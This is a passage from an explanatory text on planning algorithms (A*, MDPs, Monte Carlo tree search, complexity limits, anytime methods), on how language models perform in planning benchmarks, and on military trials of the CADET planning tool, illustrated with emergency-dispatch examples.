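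| 1. Move C from A to the table | C is clear; C is on A | C is on the table; A is clear | C is on A |
| 2. Move B from the table onto C | B and C are clear; B is on the table | B is on C | B is on the table; C is clear |
| 3. Move A from the table onto B | A and B are clear; A is on the table | A is on B | A is on the table; B is clear |

The planner assumes that an action changes only what is in that action's list of effects. This keeps the description of each action short, but the plan can fail if the designer left out an effect that matters.

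The puzzle is famous because a planner that completes one part of the goal before starting on the other has to undo its work. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, B and C then both sit on top of A. The dispatcher who sent crew A to the cyclist before considering the heart patient made a similar mistake.

### How fast the options multiply

If b actions are possible at every step, there are b^d sequences of d steps. With ten actions, there are 10 billion ten-step sequences and 10^20 twenty-step sequences. According to Helmert's university course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a well-written search program can process about 30 million states a second on one processor core. At that rate, it would take under six minutes to search the ten-step sequences but more than 100,000 years to search the twenty-step sequences. A computer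 a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

Many sequences lead to the same state, so a planner can save work by remembering which states it has already reached. With blocks, we can count the states exactly. Put n blocks in a row, in one of n! orders, and cut the row into k towers. There are n − 1 gaps, and k − 1 of them need a cut. The order of the towers on the table doesn't matter, so we divide by k!. The number of arrangements is therefore

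Σ (n!/k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), added up for k = 1 to n,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the cuts. For three blocks the sum is 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. It grows quickly after that:

| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to visit them all at 30 million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 2 seconds |
| 12 | 12,470,162,233 | 7 minutes |
| 15 | 6.6 × 10^13 | 25 days |
| 18 | 5.9 × 10^17 | 620 years |

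A planner may run out of memory before it runs out of time. According to Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, searches that always continue from the most promising state need memory that grows exponentially with the length of the solution. A depth-first search, which follows one sequence as far as it can before trying another, needs much less memory but can spend a long time on a bad sequence.

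### A* search

Planners avoid most of these states by estimating how far each one is from the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, described the best-known method, called A* ("A star"). For each state n that the search has reached, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

A* always continues from the state n with the lowest g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the cost from n to the goal. It stops when that state is a goal.

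Suppose an ambulance can reach Ash Street in 4 minutes or Mill Lane in 2. The program estimates the rest of each journey from the straight-line distance at the ambulance's top speed, which gives 3 minutes from Ash Street and 9 from Mill Lane. The estimated totals are 7 and 11 minutes, so A* continues from Ash Street and finds that the drive from there to the patient actually takes 4 minutes. The complete route takes 8 minutes, which is less than the 11 estimated through Mill Lane, so A* returns it without exploring beyond Mill Lane. A program with no estimate would have started with Mill Lane because it is closer to the station.

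If h never exceeds the true remaining time, A* always returns a fastest route. Any faster route would have to pass through a place still waiting to be explored, and A* would have picked that place first because its estimated total would be lower. Hart and colleagues also showed that, under mild assumptions, no other method with the same information and guarantee examines fewer states. The guarantee fails when h is too high. If the drive from Mill Lane really took 3 minutes instead of the estimated 9, A* would still return the 8-minute route and miss one that takes 5.

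Where straight-line distance doesn't help, as with blocks or rescue operations, a planner can get an estimate by solving an easier version of the problem. Weld and Fox's lecture slides give two examples. The first ignores all preconditions, so any block can move at any time, and the three-block puzzle takes two moves. The second ignores that actions can make facts false, so B stays clear even with A on top of it, and the puzzle takes three moves, which is the correct number. Neither version can overestimate in this puzzle, because any plan that works in the real problem also works in the easier one.

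The second estimate is more informative but takes longer to calculate. Bylander proved that finding the shortest plan can be very hard even when actions never make anything false. Practical planners therefore often use a rough estimate of the easier problem's solution, and may no longer guarantee an optimal plan.

### Hierarchical task networks

A planner can also search less if experts have written down how to do common tasks. In a hierarchical task network, each large task comes with one or more methods for splitting it into smaller ones, and the planner keeps splitting until only basic actions remain. Suppose evacuating a hospital involves four large tasks, and experts have supplied three methods for each. The planner then has 3⁴ = 81 combinations of methods to consider, even if the finished plan contains dozens of actions.

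Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, describe a US Army planning tool called CADET that uses this kind of expansion. A commander enters a course of action as roughly 2 to 20 high-level tasks, and CADET turns it into a schedule of up to 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. For example, its knowledge base includes a method for passing a unit through a friendly unit's defensive line. The method checks for enemy artillery within range and, if it finds any, adds an enemy bombardment and a response to the plan.

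CADET is fast partly because it does not compare alternatives at each step or go back to change an earlier choice unless the user intervenes. It therefore cannot guarantee the best plan. Kott and Ownby acknowledge that it fills in a strategy people have devised rather than inventing one. The method also assumes that the experts' list is good enough for the situation.

### Markov decision processes

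The methods so far mostly assume that each action has a known result. A Markov decision process drops this assumption and gives each possible result a probability. The planner's answer is a policy, which specifies an action for every state it might reach. It finds the best policy with an equation that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s:

V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

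V(s) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state.

Suppose an ambulance can take a ring road, which always takes 9 minutes, or try a bridge that is 4 minutes away. The bridge is clear 80 per cent of the time, and the patient is then 3 minutes further on. If it is jammed, the crew can wait, which brings the rest of the drive to 16 minutes, or turn back, which brings it to 12. The planner works backwards. Turning back is better, so V is 12 when the bridge is jammed and 3 when it is clear. The expected time by the bridge is

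4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.8 minutes.

The bridge is slightly faster than the ring road on average, so a planner that minimises average time will choose it. But this is the wrong choice for a patient who needs help within 10 minutes, because the bridge is too slow one time in five and the ring road is always fast enough. To plan for the deadline, the designer has to include the time remaining in each state, which can multiply the number of states by 30 if the clock counts down from 30 minutes.

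The equation also requires that the current state contain everything relevant to what happens next, that the planner know the state, and that the probabilities be right. Solving it can take a lot of computation, because the planner needs a value for every state it might reach. The amount depends heavily on how the designer describes the states. An example in *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019), with three blocks and two locations, has 2^24, or about 17 million, combinations of facts. Only 44 states remain after ruling out impossible combinations, such as two blocks that are each on top of the other.

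### Monte Carlo tree search

When there are too many states to value each one, a planner can sample possible futures. Monte Carlo tree search, which became widely used in programs for the board game Go after 2006, repeats four steps. The program follows the most promising sequence of actions it has recorded, adds a new action at the end, simulates what might follow, and uses the result to update the average score of every action in the sequence.

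The program has to divide its simulations between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. A common rule chooses the action with the highest value of

average score + k√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried this action, N is the number of simulations from this state, and k controls how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 simulations, action A has an average of 0.60 from 80 trials and action B has 0.50 from 20. With k = 1.4, A gets 0.94 and B gets 1.17. The next simulation goes to B, despite its lower average, because 20 trials leave more doubt about its true value.

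The designer needs only a simulator, not an estimate of the distance to the goal or a table of probabilities, and can stop the search at any time. The results depend on how realistic the simulator is and which futures it happens to sample. If a plan fails only when an opponent plays one particular sequence of three moves, with 20 choices for each move, random simulations will find that sequence about once in 8,000 attempts. The search later concentrates on stronger moves, so it may find the danger sooner, or it may run out of time first.

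### Why the dispatcher's problem is easy

Some problems with a huge number of options have a structure that makes searching unnecessary. The dispatcher's original problem is one of them. In 1955 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published the Hungarian method for assigning people to jobs, and later versions run in time proportional to n³ for n people and n jobs. The earlier example with the cyclist and the heart patient is small enough to solve by hand:

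| Minutes to arrive | Cyclist | Heart patient |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 4 | 5 |
| Crew B | 6 | 20 |

The planner first subtracts the smallest number in each row from that whole row. Crew A's row becomes 0 and 1, and crew B's becomes 0 and 14. It then does the same for each column, which turns the heart patient's column into 0 and 13. Every complete assignment uses one number from each row and one from each column, so each subtraction lowers all the totals equally and leaves their order unchanged.

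The entries for sending crew A to the heart patient and crew B to the cyclist now add up to zero. No entry is negative, so no assignment can have a lower total. The actual total for this assignment is the sum of the amounts subtracted, 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 minutes, compared with 24 for the other assignment. In larger tables, two crews may have their only zero in the same column, and the method then adjusts the table further until each crew can be assigned a zero in a different column.

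For eight crews, n³ is 512, and for twenty it is 8,000. Even if each unit takes several computer operations, a machine that would need 77,000 years to check every assignment of twenty crews can find the best one in a fraction of a second with this method. The method minimises total waiting time, but a similar algorithm can minimise the longest wait.

### How deadlines and linked tasks make it hard

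The Hungarian method works because each pairing of crew and incident can be scored without knowing where the other crews go. That stops being true when crews handle several incidents each. Suppose two crews have five minor incidents lasting 30, 30, 20, 20 and 20 minutes, and must finish them all within an hour. They can do this only if one crew takes both 30-minute incidents and the other takes the three 20-minute ones. A sensible rule, giving the longest remaining incident to whichever crew is free first, misses this solution. It gives each crew a 30-minute incident followed by a 20-minute one, and the last incident finishes after 70 minutes.

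Each extra incident doubles the number of ways to divide the work, so there are about 550 billion ways to divide 40 incidents. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case. If such a method existed for one NP-complete problem, it could be used to solve all the others quickly too. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³.

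Scheduling two crews is still manageable when job times are in whole minutes, because a program can keep a table of the possible total times, and there are few of them. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works for any number of crews. Driving times make the problem harder when they depend on the order of the visits. Linked tasks make it harder still. If paramedics cannot enter a building until firefighters have made it safe, a late fire crew delays the paramedics and every patient they were due to see afterwards.

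### Formal limits on planning

General planning is probably harder than these scheduling problems. Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast general method exists for them, but nobody has proved it.

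Part of the proof shows why memory is less of an obstacle than time. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2^n states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. That plan can still be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving 20 discs from one peg to another takes 1,048,575 moves. But a program can find out whether a plan exists without writing it down. It tries each possible halfway state and checks whether a plan exists for each half, dividing those halves in the same way. About n rounds of halving are enough, and the program can reuse its memory after each check, but the number of checks can be enormous.

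The other part of the proof shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander translated the steps of a computer program into STRIPS actions, with facts recording what each memory location contains. A plan exists only if the program accepts its input. A fast method for solving all STRIPS problems would therefore give a fast method for solving every problem in PSPACE.

The difficulty remains even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (2026) reports that two preconditions and one effect are also enough to cause it, while the exact difficulty with one of each is still unknown. Bylander points out that the result does not depend on whether a planner is hierarchical, reactive or anytime. It also applies to people, since no method of thinking can make every case of the problem easy.

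Planning can be even harder when the planner cannot see the true state and must work with a probability for each state, updated from imperfect evidence. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that some of these problems are undecidable, meaning no program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. One is deciding whether any plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold.

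The result applies when plan length has no fixed limit. A program can try longer and longer plans and will eventually find a good enough one if it exists. If none exists, the program may continue forever, and no general test can determine when it should stop. A fixed limit on the number of steps removes this problem because it leaves only finitely many plans to check. A deadline can therefore make the question answerable in principle, though there may still be too many plans to check in time.

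### What the limits mean for ordinary cases

A worst-case result shows that some cases of a problem are hard, but not how often hard cases occur. When the task is to stack blocks into towers, a planner can always reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Helmert notes that such simple methods take time proportional to the number of blocks, while finding the shortest plan is NP-complete. Yet Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, offer a program that finds shortest plans and "copes pretty well with up to about 150 blocks", although visiting every arrangement of 18 blocks would take 620 years.

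That program was written for blocks and would be useless for ambulances. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that planning software works well in many fields despite Bylander's theorem, and reports his explanation that successful planners use knowledge of the particular problem. Another of Bylander's papers showed that a program can solve most STRIPS problems efficiently under certain assumptions about how problems arise, though real problems may not fit those assumptions.

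*The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) tested whether planning is easy when a short plan is enough, by analysing how the difficulty depends on the plan's length. It found that STRIPS planning is complete for a class called W[2], which makes it very unlikely that any general method can confine the rapid growth in planning time to the length of the plan alone. The time probably grows as a power of the problem's size, and that power rises with the length of the plan, much as the exponent d does in b^d.

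The practical danger for a dispatcher is unpredictable delay. A planner may solve a thousand cases in a second each and then take an hour on the next, even though that case looks no different. Average running time is therefore a poor guide to whether the planner will meet a deadline.

### Planning against a clock

An anytime algorithm reduces this danger because it always has some answer ready. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988 and described each algorithm by its performance profile, a curve that gives the expected quality of its answer after each amount of running time. The curve Q(t) in the dispatcher's stopping formula is an example. A designer can estimate the profile by running the program on many sample problems and recording how good its answer is after each second.

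Profiles can help divide time between several problems. Suppose a planner has four seconds to spend on two problems, and improves its answers as follows:

| Seconds spent | Quality on problem 1 | Quality on problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Spending two seconds on each problem gives a total quality of 1.20, while spending one second on the first and three on the second gives 1.25. When each extra second adds less quality than the one before, as it does here, the planner can find the best division by always giving the next second to the problem where it adds the most.

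Ordinary A* produces no complete route until it finishes, so it is not an anytime algorithm. Designers can change this by multiplying the estimate h by a weight w greater than 1, which makes the search head more directly for the goal. If h never overestimates, the route is at most w times as long as the shortest one. The program can start with a weight of 3, find a route quickly, and then repeat the search with smaller weights for as long as time allows. If someone interrupts it, they get a route and know how far from the best it could be.

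Some algorithms give a good answer only if their running time is set in advance. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to use them when the deadline is unknown. The planner runs the algorithm for 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keeps the best answer so far. If an interruption comes just before the 8-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the longest completed run took 4. Once the first run has finished, the planner's answer is always at least as good as a single run planned for a quarter of the available time would have given, provided that longer runs never give worse answers.

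### When more computation is worth the delay

A performance profile describes an average problem, but the value of further computation depends on the particular decision. In work published around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should do another computation only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the harm caused by the delay.

Suppose crew A will reach a patient in 8 minutes. Crew B is expected to take 10, but a detailed check of its route will show that it will actually take either 6 or 14, with equal probability. Without the check, the dispatcher sends A. After the check, the dispatcher sends B if it will take 6 minutes and A otherwise, so the patient waits 7 minutes on average, plus any delay from the check. The check is therefore worth doing if it delays departure by less than a minute.

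A computation can improve a decision only if it might change it. If a check on crew B could show only that it would take 9 or 11 minutes, the check would be worthless, because the dispatcher would send crew A either way. Similarly, a planner wastes its last ten seconds if it uses them to refine the arrival time of a crew it has already ruled out, however accurate the result.

Working out the value of a computation also takes time, so Russell and Wefald's programs used approximations. One was to judge each computation as if it were the last before acting. Like the one-step stopping rule that Svegliato and colleagues tested, this can make a program stop too soon. Suppose crew B is expected to take 10 minutes, but its route has two uncertain stretches, each equally likely to save or add 1.5 minutes. Checking one stretch can lower the estimate only to 8.5 minutes, still worse than crew A's 8,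 so the check appears worthless. But there is a one in four chance that checking both would show that B can arrive in 7 minutes.

Checking both stretches therefore saves 15 seconds on average. If each check takes 5 seconds, and the dispatcher skips the second when the first result is bad, the average delay is 7.5 seconds. The two checks are worth making together, although the approximate rule would reject the first.

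## Can language models plan, and can they do it in time?

A language model can write a plan from ordinary text, such as a dispatcher's notes of a radio call, whereas a conventional planner can start only after someone has described the problem as states, actions and effects.

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A conventional planner adds "send crew A to the hospital" to a plan only if the action's preconditions hold at that point. A language model's procedure doesn't require this check, so the model can write that line even if an earlier line sent crew A across the river.

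Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before giving a plan. They can describe the situation after each action and compare alternatives, which improves their plans considerably. But they generate this reasoning in the same way as the plan, so the checks in it can also be wrong.

Small risks add up over many steps, as in the bet on seven red marbles. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 20-step plan has an 82 per cent chance of being entirely right, and a 200-step plan has only a 13 per cent chance. These figures are rough, because a reasoning model can correct some of its mistakes before it gives the final plan.

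### From five blocks to 477

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Its block-stacking problems had at most five blocks. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so a conventional program can check them all in well under a millisecond. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced a valid plan for about 34 per cent of 600 problems.

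The researchers also replaced the names of actions and relations in the problems with unrelated words. Picking up a block became "attack", for example. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, because the rules connecting the actions stay the same. GPT-4's success rate fell to about 4 per cent at best, which suggests that it had relied heavily on familiar wording.

These results went out of date quickly. In 2024 the same group reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved about 98 per cent of the ordinary block problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones.

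Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems, and later updated their results with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks of eight types, including block problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task and could not use other software. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. One of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with random letters.

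| Tasks solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can therefore plan, at least when they receive a complete formal description and any valid plan will do. Disguised names still reduce their scores, but the best model now solves only about 6 per cent fewer problems as a result. Its working-out showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as the blocks, from the rules alone, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped with those tasks. But memory cannot explain the whole result, because on the four types of task it never recognised, the model solved only seven fewer problems with disguised names.

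Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead comes from two types of task with repetitive plans, one about making sandwiches for children with allergies and the other about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. On the other six types, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Chance may also have affected the scores, since Gemini solved four more delivery problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, and the disguise should not have made them easier.

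We can also learn little about speed from the comparison. Corrêa and colleagues report that the planners, each running on a single processor core, typically solve tasks within seconds, while the language models need large computing clusters and far more time and energy. Conventional planners are also still clearly better when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

### Where language models still fail

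A language model may return a plan that looks complete but cannot work, whereas a conventional planner that runs out of time returns no plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on 40 block problems, gradually disguising more of the names. The model solved 27 problems with ordinary names and 16 with every name disguised. It returned a plan every time, even when it failed, so a dispatcher could not have relied on it to report failure.

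Some planning skills seem to improve more easily than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 planning questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change. The gains were much smaller for judging whether any sequence of actions could lead to a given situation.

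A dispatcher can more easily judge whether crew A can leave now than whether any series of moves can get a ladder truck to the far bank before the fire spreads. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity treated success as requiring both skills and multiplied their probabilities. Under that model, a system with a 95 per cent chance on one skill and a 30 per cent chance on the other would answer correctly 28.5 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test the largest language models, which may be better at the second skill.

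A planning test can also measure how well a model reads the problem. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of the puzzle Sokoban, in which a player pushes one box along a straight corridor to a goal. The only difficulty is making the right number of moves. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 moves.

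Differences in the input and the models may explain why Corrêa and colleagues, by contrast, obtained valid plans of over 200 steps. Monti and colleagues drew the corridor as a row of typed characters, and they attribute most errors to miscounting its length. Corrêa and colleagues tested stronger models and supplied a formal list of facts, which probably made the layout easier to follow.

### Searching for a move in Go

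Planning against an opponent is harder because a good move has to survive the best reply. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, tested this with 600 life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which a player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. They compared language models with a basic Monte Carlo tree search and with KataGo, a Go program that uses a trained neural network to guide its search. Both search programs could run only 200 simulations per problem. This table shows how often each system found a correct first move without a list of options:

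| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 21% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 28% | 11% | 4% |
| Basic tree search | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| KataGo | 49% | 46% | 43% |

Gemini did better than KataGo on the easy problems, but KataGo found more than twice as many correct moves on the others. When the researchers let Gemini choose from four options, its score on the hard problems rose to 33 per cent, only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Each language model's score is an average across several ways of presenting the board, which for some models included pictures. Some of the errors came from misreading the board.

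More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. On the hard problems without options, Kimi-K2.5 generated about 32,000 tokens per problem and got 4 per cent right, while DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 2,600 and got 6 per cent right. The more successful models usually considered the correct move earlier and spent more of their reasoning on it. This fits Russell and Wefald's rule of computing only what might improve the decision.

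### When the world does not wait

The puzzle or board in these tests stays the same until the model has answered. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that continue while the model is working. The player crosses several lanes of traffic, steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, or cooks soup with a partner who acts independently.

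The games measure time in tokens, so the results do not depend on the computer's speed. The game advances one step for every 32,000 tokens the model generates under the lowest time pressure, and for every 4,000 under the highest. If the model has no action ready, the player continues in the same direction or stands still, depending on the game.

The researchers compared three designs. A reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without lengthy reasoning, to choose one action at every step. A planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that could work through several steps of the game before returning a sequence of actions.

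The combined design, called AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 worked on a longer plan without interruption. Towards the end of each step, V3 chose an action using the latest state of the game and whatever R1 had written so far, so it did not have to wait for R1 to finish. The average scores on games of medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved, were:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Combined |
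|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent did best when it had plenty of time, but was almost useless under high time pressure because its plans were out of date when they arrived. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while R1 planned from its old position, and then hit a wall when it followed the finished plan. The reactive agent always answered in time but did not look far ahead. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while the combined design's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

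Reasoning models are usually poor anytime algorithms, because they may have no usable answer when interrupted. When Wen and colleagues cut R1 off after 4,000 tokens, it scored about 0.01 on average. Asking a model to be brief did not solve the problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded the reasoning limit in its settings.

The combined design was not always best. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games, at 4,000 tokens per step, it averaged 0.39, while the reactive agent averaged 0.42. Under enough time pressure, reading advice from an unfinished plan may take more time than the advice is worth.

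The researchers also ran the games against a real clock, and the combined design again did best. Each step lasted six minutes, because DeepSeek's service took that long to generate about 8,000 tokens. That is nearly as long as the Vincennes' whole encounter with the airliner. Faster computers would shorten the steps, but this test does not show that the design could help in an emergency that lasts only a few minutes. The researchers also compared language models only with one another, so the results do not show whether people would have done better.

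### Adding a checker or a solver

A conventional program can provide the check that a language model lacks, an arrangement that Kambhampati and colleagues called LLM-Modulo in 2024. The model proposes a complete plan. Beginning from the starting state, the program tests each action's preconditions and then applies its effects. If an action is impossible or the plan misses the goal, the program reports the error and the model proposes another plan. Checking is quick because the program has only one plan to follow.

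Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of a set of block problems when it could revise its plan up to 15 times with a checker, compared with about 34 per cent in an earlier test without one. With disguised names, it solved only about 10 per cent. If each attempt at an ordinary problem had an independent 34 per cent chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 1 − 0.66¹⁵, or 99.8 per cent. The model must therefore have kept failing on some of the same problems, and a dispatcher would gain little by waiting for more attempts at those.

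Reasoning models can also benefit from a separate checker. Monti and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which o1-preview solved 10 to 12 per cent of Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43 per cent in an LLM-Modulo system, which adds such a checker. The checker has to be separate because a model may miss its own errors. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models struggled to correct their own plans, though newer models may do better.

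Another hybrid uses the language model only to translate an ordinary description of the problem into a formal one, which a conventional planner then uses to find the plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this translation, in which a planner checks whether it can use the formal descriptions, though a usable description can still be wrong.

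Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner for the corridor puzzle. People had already written the rules of the game, so the model only had to describe each corridor. Accuracy improved modestly. In 320 runs, only seven errors came from descriptions that the planner could not read. More often, the model described a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner solved that corridor correctly. A checker with an outdated map would likewise approve a route over a closed bridge.

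If a planning problem already has a reliable formal description, a language model may add nothing. Debnath and colleagues tested rules for sending some problems to Qwen, a language model, and others to a conventional solver. The solver could solve every problem in the test, so using Qwen could not raise the success rate. Rules based only on a problem's structure gave success rates between 23 and 73 per cent. The best rule reached 99 or 100 per cent after the researchers adjusted it using 140 examples of Qwen's successes and failures. They did not measure whether using Qwen saved any time.

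### Do language models have human biases?

A plan can pass every check and still rely on a biased estimate. If a caller guesses that a road will be clear in ten minutes, a language model's own estimate might stay too close to that number, as people's estimates often do.

Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun tested several GPT models for anchoring, in a study first released in December 2024. Numbers in the question often shifted the models' answers. Telling a model to ignore the number, or to reason step by step, did not reliably remove the effect. A dispatcher therefore cannot assume that a model told to disregard a caller's bad guess will do so.

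Anchoring is one of many biases that researchers have found in language models. In 2025, Simon Malberg and colleagues published about 30,000 tests of 20 models for 30 biases, and found each bias in at least some of the models. In the same year, Yang Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter to managers, and found that the models answered like people in almost half the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical solution, but more biased on questions of preference, such as how much risk to take.

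Some biases are stronger in language models than in people. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded a question without changing the choice.

These studies used older models than the best ones in the planning tests, and did not examine how a deadline affects bias. Some of the classic experiments appear in models' training text, so a model may answer a famous question correctly and still show the bias it tests for when the setting is unfamiliar. A dispatcher who asks a model whether to send a second crew could also ask whether to hold it back. If the model answers "no" to both, its advice depends on the wording and the dispatcher should not rely on it.

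## What happened when planning staffs were tested against planning software?

Since about 2000, the US military has sponsored several trials in which trained staff and planning software worked on the same kind of problem. These trials compare software with professional planners, which tests between language models and other programs do not. Some controlled for differences in preparation, information and presentation much better than others.

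### CADET and the disguised plans

An Army staff turns a commander's outline of a battle into a detailed timetable of what each part of the force should do in each period. CADET, the Army planning tool described earlier, does the same job. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) compared CADET's timetables with ones officers wrote by hand.

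The trial used five brigade attack scenarios from Army exercises, along with the original outlines and the staffs' own timetables. CADET worked from the same outlines. A retired officer then reviewed its plans, so the trial compared a staff with software plus one editor, though the officer changed or deleted no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries.

A judge might mark a plan up or down because it looks computer-made, so the researchers prepared two versions of every plan. They typed up each staff timetable once in its original style and once with uniform terms and correct spelling, to make it look like computer output. They left one copy of each CADET plan unchanged and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the other. Nine officers, from major to colonel, each received four plans to grade from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical of current practice. They did not know who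 had written the plans, and none saw two from the same scenario.

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality, but the trial was too small to establish that. Nine judges with four plans each give 36 gradings, or 18 for each side. The standard error of the difference is then

2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.67.

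A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from CADET scoring 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better. The interval is approximate because it treats each judge's four gradings as independent. A deficit of 1.5 points, on a scale where 5 is a typical score, could matter a good deal to the people carrying out the plan.

Without the disguises, the researchers would have found CADET half a point ahead, since in their original styles its plans averaged 4.4 and the staffs' 3.9. The overall averages imply that the disguised versions averaged about 4.0 for CADET and 4.9 for the staffs. Both sets of plans therefore scored higher when they looked computer-made. With about nine gradings for each version, chance could easily explain this, but a tidy layout may also have helped.

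The time saving is clearer, though smaller than the paper claims. CADET ran for less than two minutes per plan and the editor spent about 20 minutes on review, or roughly 0.4 person-hours in total. A staff of four or five officers working for three or four hours uses about 16 person-hours. CADET therefore reduced labour about 40-fold, while Kott and colleagues claim "almost two orders of magnitude", or nearly 100-fold. The commander's wait for a plan would shrink by less, from three or four hours to about 22 minutes.

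Nobody timed the original staffs, so the 16 person-hours are an estimate from people who had taken part in similar exercises or watched them. The figure for CADET also excludes the time needed to enter the outline, because the researchers expected future headquarters to send it in digital form.

A person spent nearly all of CADET's 22 minutes reading and correcting the plan, so a program ten times as fast would have saved less than another two minutes. Users had trouble following CADET's timetables even though the format was standard. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table works well as shorthand for the planner's own reasoning but doesn't explain that reasoning well to others. Some judges also disliked the amount of detail, apparently because they thought a staff had wasted time on it.

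In a second experiment, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, two teams of eight officers worked through the Army's full planning process. One team planned by hand and the other used a set of tools that included CADET. The team with the tools finished much sooner, with plans of similar quality. The experimenters saw no sign that the software made plans predictable to an enemy, which some officers had feared. But only one team used each method, so the results could reflect differences between the officers as much as the effect of the tools.

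Judges in these experiments could assess whether a plan looked feasible, but not whether it would have worked against an enemy who reacted to it.

### RAID against a staff of four

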